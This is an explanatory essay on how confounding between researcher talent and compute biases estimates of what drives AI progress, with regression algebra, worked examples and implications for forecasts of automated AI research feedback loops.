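# Researcher talent or compute? Confounding in estimates of what drives AI progress

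## What is being estimated, and why it matters for forecasts

AI research needs people to think of ways to build better systems, and computing power ("compute") to test their ideas. Both have grown very fast. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). AI systems have improved greatly over the same period. Economists and forecasters want to know how much of that improvement came from better researchers and how much from more compute.

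Suppose a rich lab has famous researchers and tens of thousands of chips, while a poor lab has recent graduates and a few hundred chips. The rich lab gets far better results. This fits both the view that talent drives progress and the view that compute does, so it gives people who hold either view no reason to change their minds. Most of the available evidence on AI progress is confounded in this way.

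### Talent and compute

Talent, or human capital, here means what researchers would contribute to results if everyone had the same compute, data and support. Nobody observes this directly, so analysts use track-record measures, which estimate talent from past results such as citations, publication venues or the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each).

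Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, calls talent "a quantifiable input" and compares countries by it. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, the comparison uses the list of authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences. That list grew from 9,617 people in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. Some of the growth must come from able people entering the field and some from the conference getting larger, but a count of authors cannot separate the two. It also doesn't measure what equipment each author had.

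Compute also needs to be split by use. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model, while experimental compute goes into all the trial runs before it, which researchers use to test ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that final runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates out inference compute, which runs models after training, because a lab that uses AI systems as researchers needs inference compute to run them.

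### The research production function

A research production function relates research output to its inputs. In its simplest form it reads:

log Y = γ log H + β log C + ε

Y is output, H is talent, C is compute, and ε is everything else, such as data, existing knowledge, the lab's own methods and luck. The coefficients γ and β are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in output caused by a one per cent change in talent or compute, respectively, while the other inputs stay fixed. If γ were 0.3 and β were 0.6, for example, doubling talent would multiply output by 2^0.3, or about 1.2, and doubling compute would multiply it by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

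If the rich lab has ten times the talent and ten times the compute of the other lab, and produces ten times the results, the equation in base-ten logarithms becomes 1 = γ + β. Values of 0.9 for talent and 0.1 for compute fit perfectly, and so do 0.1 and 0.9. A hundred more pairs of labs with the same pattern would give a more precise estimate of the sum but no information about the split. This problem is called confounding. Talent and compute move together in the data, so an analyst can credit one with the effect of the other. Separating their effects requires data from labs where the two don't move together, and such labs are uncommon because good researchers tend to go where there is more compute.

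Comparing one year with another has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of total research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by what labs spend on each. Their calibration assumes that the number of researchers, experimental compute and total research effort all triple every year. But when both inputs grow at the same rate, the weights don't affect the average. Research effort triples whether researchers account for a tenth of the spending or nine tenths, so the trend can't show how much each input contributed.

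OpenAI provided a new example in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published its internal figures for how well its models predict text and code they have not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. OpenAI groups research and compute together in that explanation, even though it knows its own inputs better than any outsider does.

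### Can one input replace the other?

The simple equation implicitly fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, let it vary. In their model, if researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising lab increases its compute per researcher by a factor of 2^σ. Compute per researcher quadruples at σ = 2, because machines can do much of what people did, but rises by only 41 per cent at σ = 0.5, because the lab needs both.

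When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input also limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with σ at about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers working with today's compute would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. (With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula gives 2^5, or 32.) When σ is 1 or above, there is no such limit. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from lab data in two ways and reached opposite conclusions about whether the limit exists.

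### Headcount, quality and technique

In this debate, "talent" often means how many researchers there are, how good they are, or what their lab already knows how to do.

Headcount is the easiest measure to get, so most forecasting models use it. Whitfill and Wu count employees and treat them all as equally able, as they acknowledge. Tadepalli points out that, in the standard model of research, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

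Researcher quality is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask whether being twice as smart is worth as much as having twice as many researchers, and say there is very little data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) attempts to measure quality directly, using a neural network to estimate the human capital of the teams behind machine-learning papers. *TasteVal* (2026) treats one part of quality, judgement about which experiments to run, as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher with better judgement makes more progress with each unit of experimental compute. On its tasks, which AI systems carry out on a single chip, that multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points a system gains on a general index of AI capability. If talent works this way, it is hard to separate from compute, since a good researcher in effect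 adds compute.

Technique is the code, data recipes and knowledge of what failed that a lab has accumulated. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that all major developers get more performance from a unit of compute than small developers do. This advantage may reflect technique rather than the talent of a lab's current researchers. A lab can owe its technique to people who left years ago, or to experiments that only a large cluster could run, and a newcomer of ordinary ability benefits from it on the first day.

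### What a forecast takes from the answer

If compute drives most AI progress, a slowdown in the supply of chips slows that progress. If researchers drive most of it, a chip shortage has less effect, and automating research labour could speed up progress a great deal.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work through the chip case by forecasting the time horizon, which is the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled human needs) that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which grows as experimental compute grows. Let g be the growth rate of compute and r the return to research, meaning the growth in algorithmic efficiency that each unit of growth in research inputs eventually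 brings. Training compute contributes g and better algorithms contribute r × g, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to (1 + r) × g. Halving g therefore halves the horizon's growth rate.

OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues say the model rules out a software-only takeoff by assumption, because it treats compute as the only input to research.

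In an appendix they add human researchers. Algorithms now improve with a blend of compute and staff, and the horizon grows in proportion to

g + r × [(1 − a) × g + a × n]

where n is the growth rate of staff and a is labour's weight in the blend. With r at 0.95, a at 0.67 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they report that halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

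That calculation contains an error. Whitfill and colleagues credit the 0.67 to Ho and Whitfill, but there it is the weight on compute, which leaves 0.33 for labour. The error doesn't change the conclusion: if compute grows about 3.7-fold a year, Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, the corrected weight gives a cut of about 47 per cent, compared with about 43 per cent for the uncorrected one. The origin of the number matters more. Ho and Whitfill inferred it from the share of research spending that goes to compute, without measuring what the researchers or the chips achieved. That share equals the elasticity only if labs buy their inputs in the best proportions.

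A rougher calculation indicates how much could depend on that weight. Ho and Whitfill put annual growth, in natural logarithms, at 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, or 2.4 together. If compute alone produced the better algorithms, halving its growth would also halve theirs, removing 1.2 of the 2.4, the same 50 per cent as before. If researchers alone produced them, and their numbers kept growing as before, only compute's own contribution would halve, removing 0.65 of the 2.4, or 27 per cent. The first forecaster would expect nearly twice the slowdown the second does, from the same historical trends.

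The stakes are higher if AI systems take over all research work, because better AI would then mean more and better researchers. Progress would feed on itself if r exceeded 1 and no other input held it back. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

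Ho and Whitfill themselves add the missing input, experimental compute. Automation increases the number of researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so r has to be multiplied by labour's weight. If compute's weight is two thirds, an r of 1.2 to 1.9 shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6, below the 1 needed for the feedback loop to sustain itself. To reach that threshold, labour's weight would have to exceed 0.53 at the highest estimate of r and 0.83 at the lowest. This assumes that σ is 1; if people and compute substitute less easily than that, a takeoff on software alone is less likely. Other forecasts assume part of the answer. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software, and bases its simulations on that split.

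### What remains poorly measured

Cunningham and colleagues assess the quality of the data for each term in their model. They name three unknowns as the biggest: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the labs, how labs divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and how much AI systems contribute to research. They cite estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, though these do not all cover the same stages of development or scale of training. Estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

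The inputs are also poorly measured. Employee counts do not separate researchers from other staff. Estimates of the experimental share are shares of compute, but the calculation needs a share of total research spending, including salaries. The compute figures also disagree. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies nine units of experimental compute for every unit in final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu, relying on a press report about the same company and year, used one unit of research compute for every three of training. These ratios differ by a factor of 27, though the two sources probably define research and training compute differently.

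Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on inference compute for research. This spending is no longer a small matter, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues judge the evidence on whether labour can replace experimental compute to be inconclusive. It is also unclear whether larger models need proportionally larger experiments.

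Their requests to the labs include staff numbers split by seniority and by researchers versus engineers, which is the closest any of the requested data comes to measuring talent. Their model treats labour as a number of people, and they leave research taste and vision to future work.

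## How compute and data get into a researcher's track record

Analysts estimate a researcher's talent from past results, but those results also depend on compute, data and help from colleagues. Contamination is the part of a track record that reflects these resources rather than talent. It would matter little if everyone had the same resources, because it would raise all records alike.

AI researchers have very unequal resources. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024.

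Academic labs fell behind industry in access to compute during the 2010s. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and found that academic labs produced about 65 per cent of the most compute-intensive quarter in the early 2010s, but about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. They also compared the hardware behind 2,333 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, although some of them had hardware no more powerful than a typical academic group's. A model can count as notable by being highly cited or by setting a new record. Compute helps with both, so the list of notable models reflects access to compute as well as recognition.

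### Better results and more citations

Suppose a researcher invents a new training method. With more compute, she can test it on a larger model with more data, which usually raises its score on standard benchmarks. A higher score helps persuade reviewers at a leading conference, and other researchers then cite the method because they have to compare their own work with it. If she had tested it only on a small model, the idea would have been just as good, but fewer people would have noticed it.

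The largest recent test of this link found that it was weak. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. They measured each paper's hardware as the number of GPUs it reported multiplied by their theoretical top speed. Among the 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, relative to papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding hardware to the model explained less than half a per cent more of the variation. With a different way of ranking citations, the rise was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. The fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of all the reported GPU capability but 27 to 32 per cent of the citations, compared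 with about 20 per cent if there were no link.

The link between hardware and citations looks stronger in raw citation counts, because a few very highly cited papers have a large influence on the average. Ten times the hardware went with 61 per cent more expected citations. A researcher's citation total is a sum of raw counts, so it may reflect compute more than the percentile result suggests.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that hardware caused the extra citations. Well-equipped teams may have other advantages, which would make the estimate too high. Other factors suggest it is too low. All the papers in the sample got into a top conference, so the study can't detect compute's effect on acceptance. Papers that got in with little compute probably had other strengths, which would weaken the measured link between compute and citations. The study also compares papers within a topic, so it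 misses the advantage researchers gain when compute lets them work on popular topics such as large language models.

There is less evidence on whether compute helps a paper get accepted. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,889 accepted papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It also included 613 papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR. Rejected papers used less compute on average, but the two distributions were very similar. The study's conclusion that GPU power makes publication in top venues more likely is therefore stronger than its evidence. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used.

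### More attempts

Researchers usually train many versions of a model, with different settings, and report the best one. If each run has a probability p of giving a publishable result, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run has a 1 per cent chance of success, ten runs give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred runs give about 63 per cent. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends that researchers report the best score they would expect from each number of runs, so that readers can compare methods at equal budgets. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) illustrates the need for this with the well-known case of RoBERTa, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT partly because its developers tested settings more extensively.

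Selective reporting also raises the scores of commercial models. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Submitting several versions to the real site also raised the best score, even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

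Published papers leave out many of these attempts. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the GPU count in the paper with the first author's own account. First authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 per cent of cases and fewer in 15 per cent. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the paper. Chen and colleagues' hardware measure also misses repeated attempts, since its value is the same whether a team runs one experiment or a hundred on the same eight GPUs.

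### Success brings more resources

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that small early differences between scientists grow over time. Well-known scientists get more credit than others for work of the same quality, which he called the Matthew effect. They also attract money, equipment and good students, and so produce better work. Both the extra credit and the better work raise their citations.

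In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tried to isolate the effect of status by studying life scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an honour that comes with a large research budget. Papers they wrote after their appointment received about 12 per cent more citations than papers by similar scientists who had won early-career prizes. That difference combines the effects of status, money and the institute's skill in choosing people who were about to do well. Comparing only papers from the same journal removed more than a third of the difference.

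The new money could not have improved papers that the winners had already published. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched 3,636 of these earlier papers with papers by the other scientists that had appeared in the same journal and year and had nearly identical citation histories. Overall, the appointment added few citations to the earlier papers, but it added 24 over ten years to those published in the year just before it, compared with an average of 68 for the matched papers. Some of those 24 may reflect the papers' quality rather than the winners' status, since such recent papers had little citation history to match on.

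Status alone therefore seems to add little to most of a scientist's record. Status and money together added only 12 per cent to later papers, but both groups in this study were already successful and well equipped. An AI researcher who moves from a university with four GPUs to a large company gains far more equipment than these scientists did.

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises work by Gofman and Jin, who counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that AI researchers in industry received twice as many citations as those in academia, although they published less. This could be because companies provide better resources or because they hire people whose work would have been highly cited anywhere.

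### Colleagues, engineers and private data

A large training run needs engineers who can coordinate thousands of chips and deal with hardware failures. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic groups often lack such specialists because doctoral students tend to work alone or in small teams. Companies also have large private datasets. A researcher who joins a well-staffed lab benefits from its engineers and data, and each co-author of a resulting paper can list it as a full publication.

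Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, measured which institutions gained when compute and data became more important. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and deep learning spread quickly through AI research. Ahmed and Wahed used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. From the papers at the 47 conferences outside AI, they estimated how many papers each kind of institution would have published at the ten AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off.

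46 large technology companies published 44 more papers per conference per year than that estimate, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 6 fewer. With a different ranking, the gain for the top 50 universities was 19 papers instead of 40.

Much of the increase came from joint work. Companies of all kinds published 41 more papers per conference per year with universities, but only 8 more on their own. Papers with top-50 universities accounted for 26 of the 41, while papers with universities ranked 301 to 500 accounted for only 4. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the large technology companies' gain fell from 44 papers to 22. Most citation counts and h-indexes don't divide credit this way, so a researcher with well-equipped collaborators gets a longer record.

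Ahmed and Wahed attribute the changes largely to compute, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on who gained. Deep learning made GPUs, large datasets and people who understood neural networks more valuable at the same time, and companies were acquiring all three. Ahmed and Wahed try to test compute separately by using an annual figure for the compute behind the best-known models. Because that figure is the same for every institution, they can't use it to separate the effect of compute from the effect of anything else that grew over the same years.

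### Two equal researchers over five years

This example uses invented numbers to show how these advantages combine. Ana and Ben are equally able. Each writes four papers a year, and each run has a 1 per cent chance of giving a result good enough for a top conference. Ben has enough compute for 10 runs per paper and Ana has enough for 100, so about 10 per cent of his papers and 63 per cent of hers reach a top conference. A top-conference paper receives ten citations in each year after publication, and any other paper receives two.

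After two years, a company hires Ana because of her record. She can now do 300 runs per paper, and 95 per cent of her papers are accepted at a top conference. Their expected records are as follows.

| End of year | Ben: top papers so far | Ben: citations so far | Ana: top papers so far | Ana: citations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 11 | 5.1 | 28 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 33 | 8.9 | 85 |
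| 4 | 1.5 | 66 | 12.7 | 180 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 111 | 16.5 | 313 |

Most of the gap comes from Ana's original advantage. Without the new job, she would still have finished with 12.7 top papers and 283 citations.

An outsider who saw only these records would conclude that Ana was a much better researcher than Ben. With 10 runs per paper, Ben would need a good result from about one run in ten to match her original success rate. In these records, having ten times the compute looks the same as having ideas that work ten times as often.

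The example exaggerates the effect. Real runs are not independent, and many papers succeed because of a new argument, dataset or question that needs little compute. If compute mattered this much in practice, Chen and colleagues would probably have found a much stronger link between compute and citations, even among accepted papers.

### Access is partly earned

Defenders of track records can reply that Ana's job offer was not due to chance, because labs with a lot of compute try to give it to able people. If they succeed, a record that reflects access is also evidence of talent.

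A simple model makes this more precise. Let a researcher's record be R = T + aC + e, where T is talent, C is compute, a is the effect of compute on the record and e is chance. Let compute depend partly on talent, C = sT + u, where s is the strength of sorting (the tendency of more talented researchers to work where there is more compute) and u is access that has nothing to do with talent. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

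R = (1 + as)T + au + e

If s is positive, talent raises the record both directly and by attracting compute. The record still tends to rank people correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. With a at 0.5 and s at 1, a talent gap of one unit becomes a gap of 1.5 units in the record. The term au adds errors to the ranking, which are large when access depends mostly on luck.

Access to compute depends partly on luck. Merton gave the example of the French Academy, which has only forty seats, so someone almost as good as the fortieth member gets none of the benefits of membership. Jobs with large amounts of compute are also limited in number. Where a researcher works also affects access for reasons unrelated to ability. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that several leading industry labs belong to companies that sell cloud computing, and these labs can use it free or at a discount.

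Chen and colleagues provide a rough check on the reply. If authors earned their hardware through past success, controlling for that success should remove much of the link between hardware and citations. When they controlled for authors' earlier citations, publishing experience and the standing of their institutions, the estimated link fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points. This suggests past success explains little of the link, but it doesn't settle how much talent explains, because earlier citations are a contaminated measure of talent.

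### How exposed each measure is

Track-record measures differ in how much compute and data confound them. There is direct evidence mainly for citations, and weaker direct evidence for venue. The other ratings below are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | How resources affect it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Citation total | Better results, popular topics and status; a few hits dominate the sum | High |
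| Citation percentile within a topic and year | Better results and status, but hits count for less | Moderate |
| h-index | More projects to run or join, with full credit for every co-author | High |
| Venue | Higher benchmark scores may persuade reviewers | Probably moderate |
| Employer | The employer provides the compute | Very high |
| Pay | Rich labs can pay more for the same person, and they bid for people with strong records | High |
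| Contest results | More compute, data or attempts, unless the rules limit them | Low to high |

The h-index limits the influence of a single hit, but it never falls, so it still reflects the benefits of a well-equipped job long after a researcher has left. Employer is the worst measure for separating talent from compute, because it largely determines how much compute a researcher has. It still gives some information about talent, because hiring committees can judge things that don't appear in publications. Pay can also reflect these things, since an employer sees a researcher's code and judgement at first hand.

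Combining several of these measures doesn't remove the problem if the same resources raised all of them. This also applies to the neural-network estimate of human capital in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, to the extent that it learns from authors' past results.

How well contest results measure researchers' ability depends on the rules. The 2012 ImageNet winners succeeded partly because they used GPUs, and companies could improve their Chatbot Arena scores by entering more versions of their models. Organisers can remove much of this confounding by giving every entrant the same compute, data and number of attempts, but the results then measure ability only on tasks small enough for a contest.

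## Which way the bias runs

If a track record used to measure talent partly reflects compute, a regression that also includes compute will make compute look less important than it is, but will not raise talent's estimated effect. Random error in the record makes talent look less important and can make compute look more so. Some algebra shows why, and which error has the larger effect when both are present.

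### A model of talent, compute and track records

Let y, s and c be the logarithms of output, talent and compute. The production function is then

y = γs + βc + u

where γ and β are again the elasticities of talent and compute, and u is everything else. Sorting links talent to compute:

s = δc + r

Researchers with 1 per cent more compute are on average δ per cent more talented. This equation only describes who works where, so it holds whether talent attracts compute or compute attracts talent. The remainder r is talent that compute does not predict, as when an excellent researcher works at a poor university. Here r no longer stands for the return to research.

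Analysts do not see s. They see a track record, whose logarithm is

m = s + κc + e

Here κ is contamination, the amount by which compute raises the record of a researcher of given talent, and e is noise. A last quantity compares talent with noise among researchers who have the same compute:

λ = var(r) / (var(r) + var(e))

If λ is 1, differences between their records come entirely from talent. If λ is 0.5, half the variation is noise. Unless stated otherwise, r, e and u are unrelated to compute and to each other.

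The example below uses invented numbers: γ = 0.30, β = 0.15, δ = 0.5 and var(r) = 1. Doubling talent raises output by 23 per cent, and doubling compute raises it by 11 per cent. These elasticities are close to the ones that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* reports for computer vision, but the strength of sorting is a guess. For the few results that also depend on how much compute varies, var(c) is 4, so a typical lab has about seven times as much compute as the middle of the range, or about a seventh as much.

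### Leaving out one input

Suppose an analyst has no measure of talent and relates output to compute alone. Substituting the sorting equation into the production function gives

y = (β + γδ)c + γr + u

The estimated effect of compute tends to β + γδ, or 0.30 in the example, which is twice the true value. Economists call the excess, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It equals the effect of the missing input, γ, multiplied by the amount that input rises with the included one, δ. More data does not remove the bias, because the estimate only gets closer to 0.30. Studies of schooling and wages have the same problem, because people who stay in education longer may also be more able.

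If a second analyst measures talent perfectly but ignores compute, the estimated effect of talent tends to γ + βθ, where θ is the average rise in log compute for each unit of log talent. In the example θ is 1, so the estimate is 0.45 instead of 0.30. Together, the two analysts attribute 0.75 to talent and compute, although the true elasticities add up to 0.45, because both analysts count the shared part.

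Even with a bad measure of talent, the second analyst can get an estimate that is almost exactly right. If compute contaminates the record with κ = 0.4 and the noise has variance 0.25, leaving out compute gives an estimate of 0.31 for talent. The regression still credits compute's effect to talent, but contamination also widens the differences between records, so each unit of record goes with less output. The two errors nearly cancel only because of the values chosen here, and the analyst couldn't tell from the regression results whether they had.

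### Including both

A better study regresses output on the track record and compute together. Such a regression estimates the effect of each from the variation that the other does not predict. Compute predicts (δ + κ)c of the record, which leaves

m − (δ + κ)c = r + e

Of this remainder, only r affects output, and r makes up a fraction λ of its variation. Talent's coefficient therefore tends to γλ.

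Compute gets what is left. Output rises by β + γδ in total with each unit of c. The record rises by δ + κ at the same time, and the regression has already credited the record with γλ per unit. Subtracting that credit gives compute a coefficient of

β + γδ − γλ(δ + κ) = β + γ[(1 − λ)δ − λκ]

Noise combined with sorting produces the term (1 − λ)δ, which raises the estimate, while contamination produces the term λκ, which lowers it.

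Suppose compute does not contaminate the record, but the record is half noise (κ = 0 and λ = 0.5). Talent's coefficient is then 0.15, half its true value, because the regression counts random differences between records as differences in talent, though they have no effect. This shrinking is called attenuation. Compute's coefficient is 0.225, which is too high, because labs with more compute have better researchers than their noisy records indicate, and the regression attributes the difference to compute.

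The pattern changes when the record is more precise but contaminated. With κ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, talent's coefficient is 0.24 and compute's is 0.084, little more than half its true value. If two researchers have equal records but one had far more compute, she is probably less talented, because compute helped to produce her record. Her lower talent offsets part of the output she gains from extra compute. The regression treats equal records as equal talent, so it underestimates compute's effect.

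Contamination does not affect talent's coefficient, γλ, because the regression includes compute, which removes everything in the record that moves with it. Only noise lowers talent's coefficient from 0.30 to 0.24. Without noise, talent's coefficient would be exactly right, and contamination would reduce compute's to β − γκ, or 0.03.

Whether compute's coefficient is too high or too low depends on a comparison of ratios. It is too low when

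κ/δ > var(e)/var(r)

For the regression to understate the effect of compute, contamination must be larger relative to sorting than noise is relative to talent. For the precise record, κ/δ is 0.8 and the noise ratio is 0.25, so this condition holds. For a record that is half noise, the noise ratio is 1, so contamination would have to exceed sorting. Junior researchers' citation records are probably much noisier than senior researchers' because they cover fewer papers. The same regression could therefore overstate the effect of compute in a sample of doctoral students and understate it in a sample of lab directors.

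### A resource nobody measured

Neither noise nor contamination by compute makes talent look too important when compute is in the regression. Another resource can do so if the analyst has no data on it. Suppose some teams have an excellent private dataset, z, which has nothing to do with how talented they are or how much compute they have. The dataset raises log output by φ and the log record by ψ per unit. Talent's coefficient becomes

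(γ var(r) + φψ var(z)) / (var(r) + ψ² var(z) + var(e))

Let κ be 0, var(e) be 0.25, var(z) be 1, φ be 0.45 and ψ be 0.5. Talent's coefficient is then 0.525/1.5, or 0.35, which is too high. Compute's coefficient is β + γδ − 0.35δ, or 0.125, which is too low. A researcher's past record now predicts output both because the researcher is talented and because they still have the dataset.

Such a resource does not always make talent look more important, because it also adds variation to the record that doesn't come from talent, much as noise does. With φ at 0.20 instead of 0.45, talent's coefficient would be only 0.27. The coefficient is too high when φ/γ exceeds ψ + var(e)/(ψ var(z)), so the resource has to matter more for current output than for the record used to measure talent.

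*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* assumes in its model that all researchers draw on the same published knowledge. It acknowledges that if the most able groups also keep trade secrets, the value of those secrets will appear in the regression as a benefit of human capital. The paper concludes that its estimates of the importance of compute would then be too low. This bias runs in the same direction as the one in the dataset example.

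A resource that rises with compute is harder to correct for. Suppose that labs with more compute always have more data, by half a unit of z for each unit of c, and nobody records the data. A regression cannot separate the two, so it adds the data's contribution of 0.45 × 0.5 to compute's own elasticity. Even with a perfect measure of talent, the estimated coefficient on compute would be 0.375 instead of 0.15. This might be the right number for a policy that gives labs both chips and data, but it overstates the effect of chips alone.

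The table below lists results from regressions that include both inputs. The last column is compute's coefficient divided by the sum of the two coefficients, which gives compute's weight in research.

| Case | Talent | Compute | Compute's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.30 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Noisy record, no contamination | 0.15 | 0.225 | 60% |
| Precise record, contaminated by compute | 0.24 | 0.084 | 26% |
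| Unmeasured dataset, unrelated to talent and compute | 0.35 | 0.125 | 26% |

Errors of this size could change a forecast. On Ho and Whitfill's estimates, a self-sustaining software feedback loop needs a labour weight of at least 0.53. If the weights in this example applied to AI software research, the true labour weight of 0.67 would be above that threshold, but the analyst with the noisy record would estimate the weight at 0.40 and rule out the feedback loop.

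### When adding talent changes little

To check whether talent confounds the estimated effect of compute, analysts often add a measure of talent to the regression. If compute's coefficient barely changes, they conclude that talent was not a serious confounder.

A very noisy record would pass this check even if sorting were strong. If λ is 0.1 and κ is 0, adding the record lowers compute's coefficient only from 0.30 to 0.285. Talent appears to have almost no effect, at 0.03, even though it accounts for half of the original 0.30.

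Pei, Pischke and Schwandt warn about this mistake in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*. They recommend making the suspected confounder the outcome, which here means regressing the track record on compute. Noise in an outcome makes the slope less precise but does not shrink it towards zero, so this test can reveal a link that the usual check misses.

Even so, the slope of the record on compute is δ + κ, so the test cannot separate sorting from contamination. A slope of 0.9 could mean that richer labs have much better researchers, or that compute inflates the records of researchers who are no better than anyone else. Chen and colleagues' link between hardware and citations has the same ambiguity.

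A slope of zero would not settle whether the record is contaminated either. *Josh found a confusing argument on page 67*, a published correction to the textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, withdrew the book's earlier suggestion that such a result should make people worry less. To measure contamination, an analyst would have to regress the record on compute and true talent together, but an analyst who had data on true talent would not need the record.

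### Errors in the compute figures

The discussion so far has assumed that compute is measured without error, but published figures usually cover only the final training run. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* had no data on the trial runs before it. If every team used, say, nine times as much compute on trial runs as on the final one, the omission would not change the estimated elasticity, because multiplying every figure by ten adds the same constant to each logarithm. In practice the ratio varies from team to team, and according to the paper, this variation should bias the estimated elasticity of compute toward zero.

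The same error can raise the estimate for talent. Let the observed figure be c + v, where v is random error, and suppose for simplicity that talent is observed perfectly. If μ is the share of real variation in the compute figures among equally talented teams, compute's coefficient tends to βμ and talent's to

γ + β(1 − μ)θ

In the example, compute varies among equally talented teams with variance 2. If the error in measuring compute has the same variance, μ is 0.5. Errors would be that large if the published figures were often wrong by a factor of about four. Compute's coefficient then halves to 0.075. Talent's rises from 0.30 to 0.375 because talent now stands in for badly measured compute, as compute did earlier for badly measured talent.

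If teams with larger final runs use a larger share of their compute for trial runs, the error is no longer random. Suppose total compute rises by 1.2 per cent whenever final-run compute rises by 1 per cent. A regression on final-run compute would then give a coefficient of 1.2 times β. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* leaves open whether large projects differ from small ones in this way.

### Compute goes to promising projects

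Labs test ideas on small models and give more compute to the ones that work. A large run then succeeds partly because of the compute and partly because the idea was good. An analyst who knows only the size of the run and its result will attribute the idea's contribution to compute, and so overestimate the effect of compute.

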